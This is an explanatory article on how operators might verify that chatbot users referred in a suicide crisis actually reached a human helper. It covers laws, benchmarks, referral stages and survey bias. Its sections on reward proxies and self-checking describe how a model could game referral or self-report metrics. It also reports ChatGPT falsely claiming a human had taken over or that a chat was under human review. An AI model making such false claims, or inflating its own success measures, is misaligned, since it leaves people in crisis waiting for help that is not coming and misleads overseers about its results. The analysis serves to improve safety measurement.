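# Verifying that a chatbot user actually reached a human helper or professional

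## What chatbots do when they refer someone, and what gets recorded

A chatbot makes a referral when it suggests that a user contact a particular person or a human-staffed service, such as a friend, a therapist, a shelter or a crisis line. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now do this when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm, and a growing number of American states require it. Verifying a referral means finding out whether the user then reached anyone, which the company that runs the chatbot (the operator) usually cannot do.

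In an ordinary case, a user types that they can't go on. Software that screens the conversation detects the sentence and displays a small message with a local helpline and a button for contacting it. The user may tap the button, phone a relative instead, or do nothing. The operator knows that the message appeared but can't see what happens afterwards on the phone or in the user's home.

### The helpline message in ChatGPT

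According to OpenAI's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT offers users local helplines, which OpenAI obtains through its partner ThroughLine. Users can reach these helplines through one-click messages. A notice such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in" may appear when OpenAI's systems detect possible distress in what the user types or in web pages open in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

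After the user clicks through to the crisis line, OpenAI "does not monitor or participate in these conversations", according to the page. It sends no ChatGPT conversations to the crisis line, the counselors cannot see the user's OpenAI account, and the user does not have to give a name. These limits protect the user and seem worth keeping, but they leave OpenAI and the crisis line with separate records and no arrangement for matching them.

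OpenAI does not state on the page whether it logs taps on the button. Even a log of taps would not show whether users reached a helper. OpenAI warns on the same page that lines can be busy and advises users to keep trying, but a log would record the same tap whether the user got stuck in a queue or talked to someone for an hour. It would also miss a user who remembers 988, the number of the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and dials it from another phone. An alert from Trusted Contact, an OpenAI feature that notifies a person the user has chosen in advance, does not prove that the user reached someone either, because it can go unread.

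### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is the usual figure for scale, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used it in August 2026. Applied to ChatGPT's claimed 900 million users, it comes to about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

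The estimate is uncertain, for reasons OpenAI acknowledges. Such conversations are rare, so small changes in the detection method can change the number considerably, and a detector that catches most of the true cases will also flag people who are in no danger. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,500 are expressing suicidal intent. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so more than four in ten flags would be false. Any count of the referrals this detector triggers would include those false flags.

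The 0.15% is also the share of users who showed signs of risk. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how many of them saw a helpline or how many spoke to one.

### What state law requires operators to count

California was early to require chatbot operators to report crisis referrals. Its law covers "companion chatbots", systems that give humanlike replies and can keep up a relationship with a user. General-purpose products like ChatGPT can fall under it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *AB 1988* (2026). Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, reproduced by Public.Law, each operator must report every year, starting July 1, 2027, how many times it issued a crisis referral notification in the previous calendar year, along with its protocols for dealing with suicidal ideation. The reports go to the state's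 Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online.

The section forbids any identifiers or personal information about users and limits the report to the items it lists. An operator that knew how many of its users had reached a counselor could publish that number elsewhere, but not in this report.

California will get a count of messages, so ten notifications to one person and one notification to each of ten people will produce the same total. If the total doubles in a year, users may be in more distress, the product may have more users, or an engineer may have made the detector more sensitive. An earlier draft of the law, preserved in LegiPlex's comparison of versions, would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. Comparing the count of detections with the count of referrals would have shown how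 often one led to the other, but still not what happened outside the chat.

Nearly a dozen states now have laws of this kind, and most of those that require a protocol for suicidal ideation also require aggregate referral data, according to Hanson's Future of Privacy Forum article, *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. Hanson notes that this data can miss people at risk, because language models respond fairly well when a user states an intention outright but poorly when the user only hints at it. In one test, a chatbot took a remark about wondering about death lately for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports a study of OpenAI's health tool in which alerts for 988 sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear in some higher-risk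 ones.

Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 shows how easily people read too much into referral counts. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*. Lines for Life, a nonprofit that runs a crisis service for teenagers, championed the bill. Its press release, *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), says that the Oregon Health Authority will receive the platforms' referral figures, and that the public will be able to see from them "whether platforms are connecting people to help".

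The enrolled text of the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) supports neither part of that description. It requires operators to post the report on a public website and gives the Health Authority no role in the reporting. The mistake is understandable, because an earlier version of the bill named the Authority until an amendment removed it, as a marked-up text from the Oregon Legislature shows. Washington also chose public posting, according to *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a summary by the law firm Miller Nash.

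The other, more important mistake is to treat a count of referrals as a count of people who reached help. Oregon operators must disclose the number of times they "provided a referral", which means giving the user the crisis line's contact information and a hyperlink. If two companies each displayed the link 100,000 times, they would publish identical numbers even if half of one company's users went on to call and none of the other's did. Lines for Life also cites research that links the launch of 988 to 11% fewer youth suicide deaths than projected, and its chief executive adds that the new law helps people make the connection. That research is evidence about the hotline. The case for the law also depends on whether a link in a chat leads people to the hotline, and the Oregon reports will contain no evidence about that.

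AB 1988, a stricter California bill, also would not have required operators to report whether a user spoke to anyone outside the company. It would have required a chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible crisis expression within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. From 2028, operators would have had to report the crisis expressions they detected, the length and conditions of each pause, and what they did in response. The Assembly passed the bill, but its author had three Senate committee hearings canceled in June 2026, the last on June 26, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), whose record dates from July 3. The legislative session has since ended, so the bill is very probably dead.

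A different measure, Adam's Law, did become law on September 10, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) carries its text. It keeps the duty to show crisis notifications and leaves section 22603 unchanged. From July 2027 it adds duties toward children. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent line, or do both. The direct connection comes close to what health services call a warm handoff, which puts the person through to a human instead of just giving them a number. However, the law does not require operators to count successful connections. From 2029, independent audits of larger companies must document how operators tested whether their safeguards work. An auditor could ask for evidence of contact, but the law does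 not require anyone to produce it.

### Tests that grade the reply

Safety testing stops at about the same place. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes an automated test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. One language model plays a user, following a persona that clinicians wrote, and talks with the chatbot. A second model reads the transcript and scores five things: whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, took appropriate action such as providing crisis resources, validated the user's feelings and kept safe boundaries. Each gets one of four marks, from "best practice" to "actively damaging", with "not relevant" for conversations that contain no risk. The early version ran each of ten personas five times.

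Belli and colleagues checked VERA-MH's scoring against 15 clinicians. An early version of the judging model matched the clinicians' marks in 60% of cases on its best dimension and 41% on its worst, and it tended to be more lenient than they were. Better calibration can fix the scoring, but VERA-MH still can't test whether a user contacts a helper, because its user is simulated.

OpenAI's published results also concern the chatbot's replies. OpenAI reported that it tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and that its automated graders scored the model 91% compliant with desired behavior, against 77% for the previous version. A newer OpenAI benchmark, built with advice from more than 80 licensed experts, assesses among other things whether the chatbot encourages users to seek human help, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man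 era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside testers work in much the same way. The company Mpathic rates chatbots' responses in long conversations with trained psychologists, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* also checked whether alerts reached parents, and its testers received none from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. OpenAI disputes that result and told reporters that the testers may have finished before the alerts became active.

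These tests are useful because a chatbot that never mentions a helpline will not send many people to one. But a chatbot could get a perfect score without any user ever calling.

OpenAI does publish what users do next inside its product. In nearly half of the teenage conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI could count this because leaving a chat is an event on its own servers, unlike a call to a crisis line.

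### Measuring a system and training one

To evaluate or train a chatbot, an operator might want to know whether its users reached a human. Evaluation can show whether a new version gets more people to a human than the old one did, and whether a competitor's claim to do so is believable. In training, this information feeds back into the model and changes how it behaves.

In reinforcement learning, the training method at issue, the model produces a reply, some procedure assigns the reply a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more likely. Developers would like to reward replies that lead a distressed person to get help, but they can only reward what they can record. So they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that outcome.

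If a model were rewarded for the number of helpline messages it showed, it could raise its reward by showing the helpline to a student who asks about the ending of *Hamlet*. This is gaming, where the recorded measure goes up but the thing it stands for does not. It can happen without any bad intent, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned the higher reward.

Sycophancy, a habit of flattering users and going along with their beliefs, is a known fault in chatbots that already arises this way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in its analysis that developers tune models to be helpful by using people's approval of answers as a proxy for helpfulness, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The committee cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often,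 on average, than answers from crowdsourced humans did.

A measure can be good enough for evaluation but unsafe as a reward. A survey that misses half of all contacts can still rank two versions of a chatbot correctly, provided it misses the same half for both. But if the survey is used as a reward, training gradually shifts the model toward whatever the survey records, including its mistakes.

### Ways of finding out

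Evidence that a contact took place can come from four sources. The chatbot can ask the user before the conversation ends or when the user returns. The operator can send the user a message or survey hours or weeks later. The receiving service can report that the person arrived, as clinics do when they write back to a referring doctor. The platform can use its own signals, such as a tap on a call button or a call that it places itself.

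These checks differ in how easily a model could game them, which matters most once the result is used to reward the model. They differ in how much effort they require from the user, who may be in no state to fill in a form, and in how much they disclose. Even the fact that someone called a suicide line is sensitive, and health-privacy law may restrict who can pass it on. They also differ in whether they can show that the contact improved the person's situation or only that it occurred. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT for months and died by suicide in February 2025. A check on whether she was in touch with a professional would have come back positive, because she also had a human therapist, but according to her mother the therapist had no idea that Rottenberg was suicidal.

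## Deciding what counts as having reached someone

Anyone who wants evidence that a user reached someone first has to decide which event counts. If a user taps the button for a crisis line, waits four minutes on hold and hangs up, one company might log a connection to help and another a failure. Their success rates could then differ widely even if their users had the same experiences.

### The stages between a suggestion and help

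A referral that works can pass through six stages:

1. Shown: the referral appears on the user's screen.
2. Tapped: the user opens the link or presses the call button.
3. Attempted: the user tries to get through, by letting the phone ring, sending a message or going to the door.
4. Answered: a human responds and the two have an exchange. This is contact.
5. Completed: the conversation runs to its end, or the user keeps the appointment.
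6. Helped: the user's situation improves because of the contact.

Users can skip stages, as when they dial 988 from memory, so an operator can't treat taps as an upper limit on contacts.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a similar model from psychiatry. In the Goldberg-Huxley model, a person in distress has to pass through a series of filters (recognition, disclosure, referral and access) before treatment begins. People drop out at each filter because of stigma, cost, waiting lists or fear of involuntary hospitalization. A chatbot has some influence over whether a user tries to make contact, but almost none over whether anyone answers.

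Call data from the 988 Lifeline give an idea of how many people drop out at that last point. Callers first choose a service from a menu, and the line then routes them to a center in their state, or to a national backup if nobody there answers in time, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that set up the line. In February 2024 the network routed 302,964 calls and answered 89% of them (SAMHSA, *2024 Performance Metrics*, 2024). The other 33,737 ended before anyone answered. At that rate, even if a chatbot persuaded every user to call, about one in nine calls would not reach a counselor.

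Crisis services use "contact" for any incoming call, text or chat. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines 988's answer rate as the percentage of contacts that get a response, so a contact can go unanswered. GAO says 988 has routed roughly 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to crisis centers since July 2022. These are attempts in the list above, and only some of them became conversations.

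### What should count at each destination

| Destination | Counts as contact | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | A counselor answers and the user talks or writes back | Hanging up in the menu or the queue; an automatic text reply |
| Clinic | A clinician or intake worker discusses the user's problem with them | A booked or missed appointment; a place on a waiting list |
| Therapist | The user has a session or a first consultation by phone | A voicemail; an unanswered email; an online booking |
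| Shelter | A worker discusses the user's need for a place, even if no bed is free | A recorded message; looking up the address |
| Peer group | The user exchanges words with a member or the facilitator | Joining the mailing list; watching a meeting in silence |
| Friend | The friend responds and the user brings up what is wrong | A message delivered or read; a chat about something else |

A workable rule is that the person reached must deal with the user's problem and not only with the booking. A booking call with a clinic receptionist therefore doesn't count, even though it is a two-way exchange with a human. If it did, most places on a waiting list would count too, since the user often had to speak to someone to get one. A shelter worker who listens and then explains that the shelter is full does count. The user still has nowhere to sleep, but whether the contact helped is a separate question.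 An operator that gets reports from clinics will have to translate the status codes in the clinics' referral software into these events.

Contact with a friend needs a stricter test than contact with a crisis line, because people talk to their friends anyway. If any exchange counted, a text about football that evening would confirm the referral. Even a message about the crisis may not be a request for help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. One of them had used ChatGPT to write a message ending a friendship that was causing distress. A system that counted messages sent to friends would have recorded this as a success.

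A completed conversation, the fifth stage, is worth recording when the service reports it, but separately from whether the caller reached someone. A caller who learns in two minutes which clinic is open at night may hang up satisfied, and nobody outside the call can easily tell this from a call that went badly.

### Different success rates from one month of referrals

In this invented example, a chatbot makes 1,000 referrals to 800 people in one month. Everyone who makes contact does so once and, for simplicity, goes through the stages in order.

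| Event | Number | Share of the 1,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Taps | 300 | 30% |
| Attempts | 180 | 18% |
| Contacts | 120 | 12% |
| Completed conversations | 90 | 9% |
| Reports of being helped | 60 | 6% |

The company could truthfully announce any of these as its success rate. It could also divide the 120 contacts by the 800 people and get 15%, or by the 180 attempts and announce that two thirds of users who tried to reach a human succeeded. The two-thirds figure mostly reflects how the crisis lines are staffed. The 6% relies on users' own reports that they were helped, which is weaker evidence than showing that the contact caused an improvement.

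A reader who sees a claim of "30% success" should ask what was counted and what it was divided by. The best single figure for whether people reached a human is the share of people who made contact, counting each person once. Here that share is 15% if the 120 contacts came from 120 different people, but 12.5% if they came from 100.

### Counting referrals or people

Whether to count referrals or people matters more than the invented example suggests, because some chatbots repeat their referrals. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then gave a stock refusal to each referral until the chatbot stopped making referrals or the user had refused ten times. Every conversation contained at least one referral, but Gemini 3.7 Flash kept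 recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01.

In this test, Gemini made about eleven referrals per conversation and Claude about one. If one in ten users of each chatbot later spoke to a counselor, the rate per referral would be about 1% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. The gap would be smaller in practice, because real users would rarely refuse ten times in a row, but it would still reflect how often each chatbot repeats a referral rather than how many users reached a counselor.

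The simplest remedy is to treat all the referrals in one conversation as a single episode. If a reply lists a crisis line, a therapist and a friend, contact with any of them makes the episode a success, and the operator records which one it was. The operator can then report the share of people with at least one successful episode over a month or a quarter.

An operator also has to decide which suggestions count as referrals. Nepal and colleagues included advice simply to be near another person. That was reasonable for a study of what chatbots recommend, but such advice has no particular destination, so nobody could later confirm that the user reached it.

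### How long to wait

Counting only contacts made before the conversation ends would miss many real ones. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents calmed down with a chatbot's help and was able to call their regular therapist in the morning. About a third of respondents said they had no professional or peer available at the moment of crisis, and immediate contact may be impossible for people in that position.

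The time allowed for a user to make contact after a referral should depend on the destination. A day seems right for a crisis line or a shelter and a week for a friend, while a clinic or a new therapist needs at least as long as the local wait for a first appointment. These windows are judgment calls, so the operator should set them before seeing results, rather than try several and publish the most flattering. It should also leave out referrals whose window is still open. Otherwise, with a 30-day window, a tally made on June 30 would count a referral from June 29 as a failure if the user hadn't made contact within a day.

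A long window has the opposite fault, because it picks up contacts that would have happened without the chatbot.

### People already in care

This fault is serious because many people who confide in chatbots already have professional help. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Of these, 71.3% were currently in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and 49.0% were in therapy. If everyone in therapy had weekly sessions (the survey did not ask), at least 49% of the sample would have contact with a professional within a one-week window, even if no chatbot had suggested it.

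The survey's results support this. Already being in therapy was the strongest predictor of whether people reported contacting a professional. The survey found no detectable association between these reports and how often a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.86. That interval is wide enough that a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

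An operator should therefore record whether the user was already in care and report the two groups separately. For someone with a therapist, a routine session is weak evidence of having reached someone. Stronger evidence is an extra call, an earlier appointment, or a session in which the user raised what they had told the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal, so her sessions would have counted as routine sessions but not as ones in which she raised what she had told the chatbot.

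In this survey, chatbot suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with reports of having contacted a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). A definition that counted only professionals would exclude this kind of contact. But the association is weak evidence that the suggestions led to the contact. Participants recalled a whole year of conversations in one sitting, so the survey can't show which came first. People with close friends may also mention them more, which would prompt a chatbot to suggest calling them.

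The wording of the question is also a problem. Participants said how much they agreed with statements such as "I contacted a friend, family member, or another person I trusted". Someone could agree with this after only leaving a voicemail, and the answer isn't tied to a particular referral. The survey therefore measured something between an attempt and a contact, as the table of destinations above defines them.

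### People who decline for good reasons

Some users have good reasons not to contact anyone. They may have already talked to their sister, or the detector may have misread a joke. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was LGBTQ+, had not come out and lived among people they described as homophobic, so advice to open up to family or friends could have done harm. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21.3% said they used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that if they went into hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

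People disagree about whether a chatbot should connect someone to a human immediately. In the survey, participants ranked six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Connecting the person to a human at once came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%, compared with about 17% for each if people had ranked at random. Participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year also favored crisis resources and handoffs less strongly than the others did. They were judging a hypothetical case, and what people prefer in a survey may not be what keeps them safe in a crisis. Still, an operator should not treat every refused handoff as a failure to persuade.

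But it is safer to keep these users in the denominator and publish the share who declined next to the contact rate, with their reasons where known. If 200 of the 800 people in the invented example declined, removing them would raise the contact rate from 15% to 20%, and the chatbot could raise it further by making refusal easy, for example by asking, "You probably don't want to call anyone right now?"

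At present, users' reasons for not seeking help would often be missing. Nepal and colleagues found that of 8,818 replies urging users to seek outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them.

### Readiness as a separate result

One user spends an hour working out what to say to her brother, then goes to bed. Another swears at the helpline message and closes the app. Neither has made contact with anyone, but Ajmani and colleagues argue that the difference between them matters. They borrow the stages-of-change model from psychology, in which people move from contemplation (they know something is wrong) through preparation to action. They propose that in a crisis, a chatbot should make a person more prepared to turn to other people while calming any intention to self-harm. It could help the user name someone supportive, practice the conversation or find a local service.

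The evidence comes from written accounts by 53 American adults, recruited in 2025 through the nonprofit Mental Health America, and from interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates. After the chatbot conversation, 20% of the 53 sought professional care, 18% talked to a peer and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent found the repeated recommendations frustrating and went to sleep.

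Ajmani and colleagues combine the first three groups and report that 60% took a positive action. At most 38% made contact by the definition used here, because a breathing exercise involves no other human and a person can seek care without getting it. The respondents had also chosen to answer a survey about using AI in a crisis, and most were satisfied with the chatbot, so neither figure would apply to users in general.

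The argument for recording readiness is that if only contact counts, a chatbot that prepares people to seek help looks no better than one that only displays a phone number, at least until some of those people act. Ajmani and colleagues suggest looking for signs of planning, for users saying that they feel ready, and for movement toward other people. But readiness may not lead to contact. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes toward it but, on average, not their behavior. Readiness is also easy to produce, since a chatbot can get a tired user to say "I'll call tomorrow."

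An operator can keep the useful part of the idea by recording readiness separately, as a stage before the attempt, and never counting it as a contact. Ajmani and colleagues themselves want evaluation to check whether the user moved from the chatbot to other people, which they note requires data from outside the chat.

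## Asking the user in the conversation

The easiest way to learn whether a user contacted someone outside the chat is to ask them the next time they open it. Their answer is a self-report. An operator can collect self-reports without an agreement with a crisis line or clinic, and they can cover conversations that no institution records, such as a talk with a friend.

### When to ask and what to remember

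Suppose a chatbot refers someone to the 988 crisis line on Monday night. The software saves a short record of the destination, the date, whether the user declined, and whether they already have a therapist. It waits for a period that depends on the destination, which is a day for a crisis line, and asks one question when the user next comes back. It saves the answer and marks the question as asked. It doesn't need to keep what the user wrote about their state of mind.

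Asking users in the same session whether they reached someone works only if they leave to make the call and then return. Five minutes after a referral, most people can truthfully say only that they intend to call.

A new thread is a poor sign of a new session because a user can continue the same thread for weeks. One of Zane Shamblin's ChatGPT threads ran from May 31 to July 4, 2025, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for his parents in their suit against OpenAI. Shamblin, 23, died by suicide three weeks after that thread ended. The time since the referral should therefore determine when the chatbot asks whether the user reached help.

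Users may not expect a chatbot to bring up an old conversation. Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT ‘Coming Alive’ Fears* describes a Reddit user whose ChatGPT opened a chat by asking how the first week of high school had gone. The user wanted to know whether it had messaged first, and OpenAI called the event a glitch. An operator can reduce this surprise by telling users, at the time of the referral, that the chatbot may later ask whether they reached someone.

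A person or program then has to code the reply by sorting it into a category. A workable set of categories is: spoke to a person there, tried and reached nobody, spoke to someone else, didn't try, would rather not say, and unclear. Real remarks can be hard to sort. After police checked on Shamblin on June 17, he told ChatGPT that he had phoned his parents. By his own account, he had told them that he hadn't done anything dumb and would call when he was ready. A coder looking for family contact might record a success, but the call would not count as contact under the test for friends and family because he hadn't brought up what was wrong.

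### Three versions of the question

| Version | Wording | What the user may mean by yes |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | "I'm so glad you called 988! It helped to talk, didn't it?" | I called; I'm going to call; talking does help people; please change the subject |
| Neutral | "Last time I mentioned 988. Did you follow up on that?" | I spoke to a counselor; I hung up in the queue; I looked at the website; I called my sister instead |
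| Specific | "Did you speak to a person there?" | I spoke to a counselor; I spoke to a receptionist; I spoke to someone there last year |

The specific version is the best of these, because a user who only reached voicemail would have to misremember or lie to answer yes. But someone who texted with a counselor might answer no, since they didn't "speak" to anyone. A better wording would be "Since Monday, have you talked or texted with a person at 988, or not?" The date rules out older calls, and "or not" makes it a little easier to say no. For a clinic, the chatbot would also need to ask whether the conversation dealt with the user's problem or only with booking an appointment.

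### Why people say yes when the answer is no

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for people's tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, measured it in an online survey of 1,800 people. In one version, a chatbot categorized each person's written answer and asked them whether the category was right. Human coders later categorized a sample of the same answers independently.

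People agreed with the chatbot far more often than the coders did. When it named someone's preferred news source, 93% of respondents confirmed the category, but the coders agreed in only 61% of cases. Across all five questions, the gap averaged about 19 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from coder error, since respondents know better than anyone what they meant. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it applied to between 10% and 40% of answers. Many people seem to have accepted a category that didn't fit because that was easier than correcting it.

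Even a modest tendency to falsely answer yes to a leading question would make a measure of contact unreliable, because most referred users don't make contact. If 15 of 100 referred users spoke to a counselor and say so, and one in five of the other 85 also says yes to a leading question, the operator records 32 contacts, 17 of which never happened.

Social desirability, the wish to give an answer that makes one look good, is a separate cause. Chatbots may reduce it. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 of 64 participants said there were things they would find easier to disclose to a chatbot, six preferred a human and the other 44 saw no great difference. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one on topics such as personal finances and crime. But people who feel comfortable can still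 distort their answers, and those interviewers hadn't given any advice. When a chatbot has urged someone to call 988 and then asks whether they did, it is checking whether they took its advice, and someone who didn't call might naturally say yes to avoid admitting it.

Some people may also want to please a chatbot they like. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, agreed more with wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a less warm one. This is indirect evidence, because accepting a wrong fact isn't the same as telling a white lie. Other evidence suggests that users aren't anxious to be nice. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. But someone giving terse commands to a work tool may behave differently from someone who has confided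 in a chatbot every night for months, and the second kind of user is more likely to receive a crisis referral.

Users who are tired of the subject have another reason to say yes, because a no may bring the helpline message back. It would be better for measurement if they ignored the question. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with a human or a small language model. Only the students interviewed by the model skipped questions, though the sample is tiny and the model asked more than twice as many questions. If people do feel free to ignore a chatbot, some false answers will become missing ones, which an operator can at least count.

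The surveys that measured acquiescence covered politics, news and jobs. They show that the error exists and in which direction, but not how large it is in answers about crisis calls.

### How a model can raise its own score

If the chatbot that made the referral also checks whether the user reached help, it words the question, chooses when to ask and interprets the reply. Any one of these can inflate the result.

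The table above shows the effect of wording. The effect of timing is harder to notice. Suppose 10 of the 15 users who spoke to a counselor mention it without being asked. If the chatbot asks only those 10 whether they reached someone, it would report a 100% success rate, even though every answer is true and the actual rate among the 100 users is 15%. The chatbot could also misinterpret an answer, for example by recording "yeah I tried them" as contact when the user had listened to hold music for ten minutes.

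The danger grows if the model also gets a reward when the user says yes. Researchers have run relevant experiments on models trained on user feedback.

The simplest remedy is a fixed question that the operator writes once and software inserts at a set time for every user with an open referral, so the model doesn't choose the wording or timing. Language models seem able to follow a script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, covered three studies, none of which reported that an interviewer invented questions or asked them out of order. The review also cites a study of user interviews in which GPT-4's improvised follow-up questions drew less detailed feedback than a list written in advance, so little may be lost by using a script.

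Even with fixed wording for the question, a model could influence the answer earlier in the conversation, for example by telling the user how proud it will be if they call. Using a separate asker, such as a plain message from the operator with answer buttons, partly separates the check from the referral. Buttons also remove the need to interpret a written reply. But the user will still see the message in the same window and may treat it as coming from the chatbot.

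When users answer in their own words, a separate coder, either a person or another model, should read the reply. The coder should see only the question, the destination and the answer. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a test environment for AI interviewers, applies a similar idea to the questions. A separate language model judges each message the interviewer writes and counts those that suggest a desired answer, build in an assumption or steer the participant. An operator could run the same count on its chatbot's messages around each check. A coder built on the same model as the chatbot may make the same mistakes as the chatbot, so people should check some of the coder's decisions.

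None of these remedies makes users more truthful. They only stop the model from adding errors of its own.

### When a chatbot claims that a human has joined

A user's statement that they spoke to someone is weak evidence that they did. A chatbot's statement that a human is now involved counts as evidence only if the operator's records show that a person took part.

In November 2025, CNN examined nearly 70 pages of Shamblin's last chats with ChatGPT and excerpts from thousands of earlier ones. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reported in *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’* that ChatGPT told him in early July that it was "letting a human take over from here" and that this person was trained for such moments. Shamblin asked whether it could do that. ChatGPT said it couldn't and that the message popped up automatically when things got heavy.

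ChatGPT sent the message again on the night he died. The complaint alleges that it appeared in five consecutive replies near the end, only one of which mentioned 988, and that ChatGPT never contacted anyone. The claims are still being litigated in a coordinated proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. But CNN's own reading of the chats supports the central claim that ChatGPT promised a human and then said it couldn't provide one. OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings, and the statement CNN quoted didn't mention the message.

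ChatGPT has made similar promises to other users. It told Allan Brooks, who believed in mathematical discoveries it had made up, that his conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Fortune (2025) reported that this was false, citing an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Adler, as Futurism reported, ChatGPT couldn't trigger a human review or detect whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Its explanation to Shamblin about automatic messages was therefore no more reliable than its original promise. In another suit, over the death of Joshua Enneking, Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT had told him imminent plans for suicide would lead to police intervention, and that nobody came even though he spent hours on his last day describing his plans.

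When a chatbot falsely claims to have handed a user over to a person, the worst consequence is that the user waits for help that isn't coming when they could be dialing a number. The claim also makes measurement less accurate. Software that searches transcripts for handoffs will count one that never happened, and a user later asked whether they talked to a person may honestly say yes because they thought they were typing to a counselor.

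Since May 2026, a claim that people are involved can sometimes be true. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that a small team of trained people reviews serious cases among adults who have signed up for the feature, before any alert goes to the person they chose. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. So "someone may look at this conversation" could be accurate, but only for a user who has enrolled. The reviewers only decide whether to send an alert and don't talk with the user, so their review doesn't count as contact with a human helper.

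An operator can check such a claim against its own logs. For a review, the logs should show who opened the case and when. For a live handoff, they should show a message from a human and a reply from the user. The software should also block the model from saying a human is involved until the logs contain such an entry.

### Asking people who have already said no

Asking can also burden the user. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) described chatbots' generic recommendations to seek help as dismissive, and one mental health professional said that giving only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". One user avoided 988 because it had once checked their location. To that user, "Did you call?" would sound like more pressure to do something they had already rejected for a reason.

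Repetition makes this worse. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, 88 people dropped out of the version with confirmation questions, compared with 43 who dropped out of an ordinary survey, although a question-by-question comparison showed no clear increase. The participants were paid survey panelists talking about the economy, and a person in crisis has more to lose from abandoning the conversation.

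A sensible limit is one question per episode, with "I'd rather not say" as an accepted answer. If the user declined the referral, the chatbot shouldn't ask later whether they went anyway. It could ask once, when they decline, what is stopping them. That is more useful to the user, and the operator learns why they refused. The operator then records a refusal and accepts that it will miss the few users who change their minds without mentioning it.

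The chatbot should also ask only for the information it needs. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, confirmed that participants tended to overshare. They revealed less identifying information when an AI tool helped them edit the transcript afterwards. Answer buttons prevent most oversharing, since a user who taps "yes" doesn't type the therapist's name.

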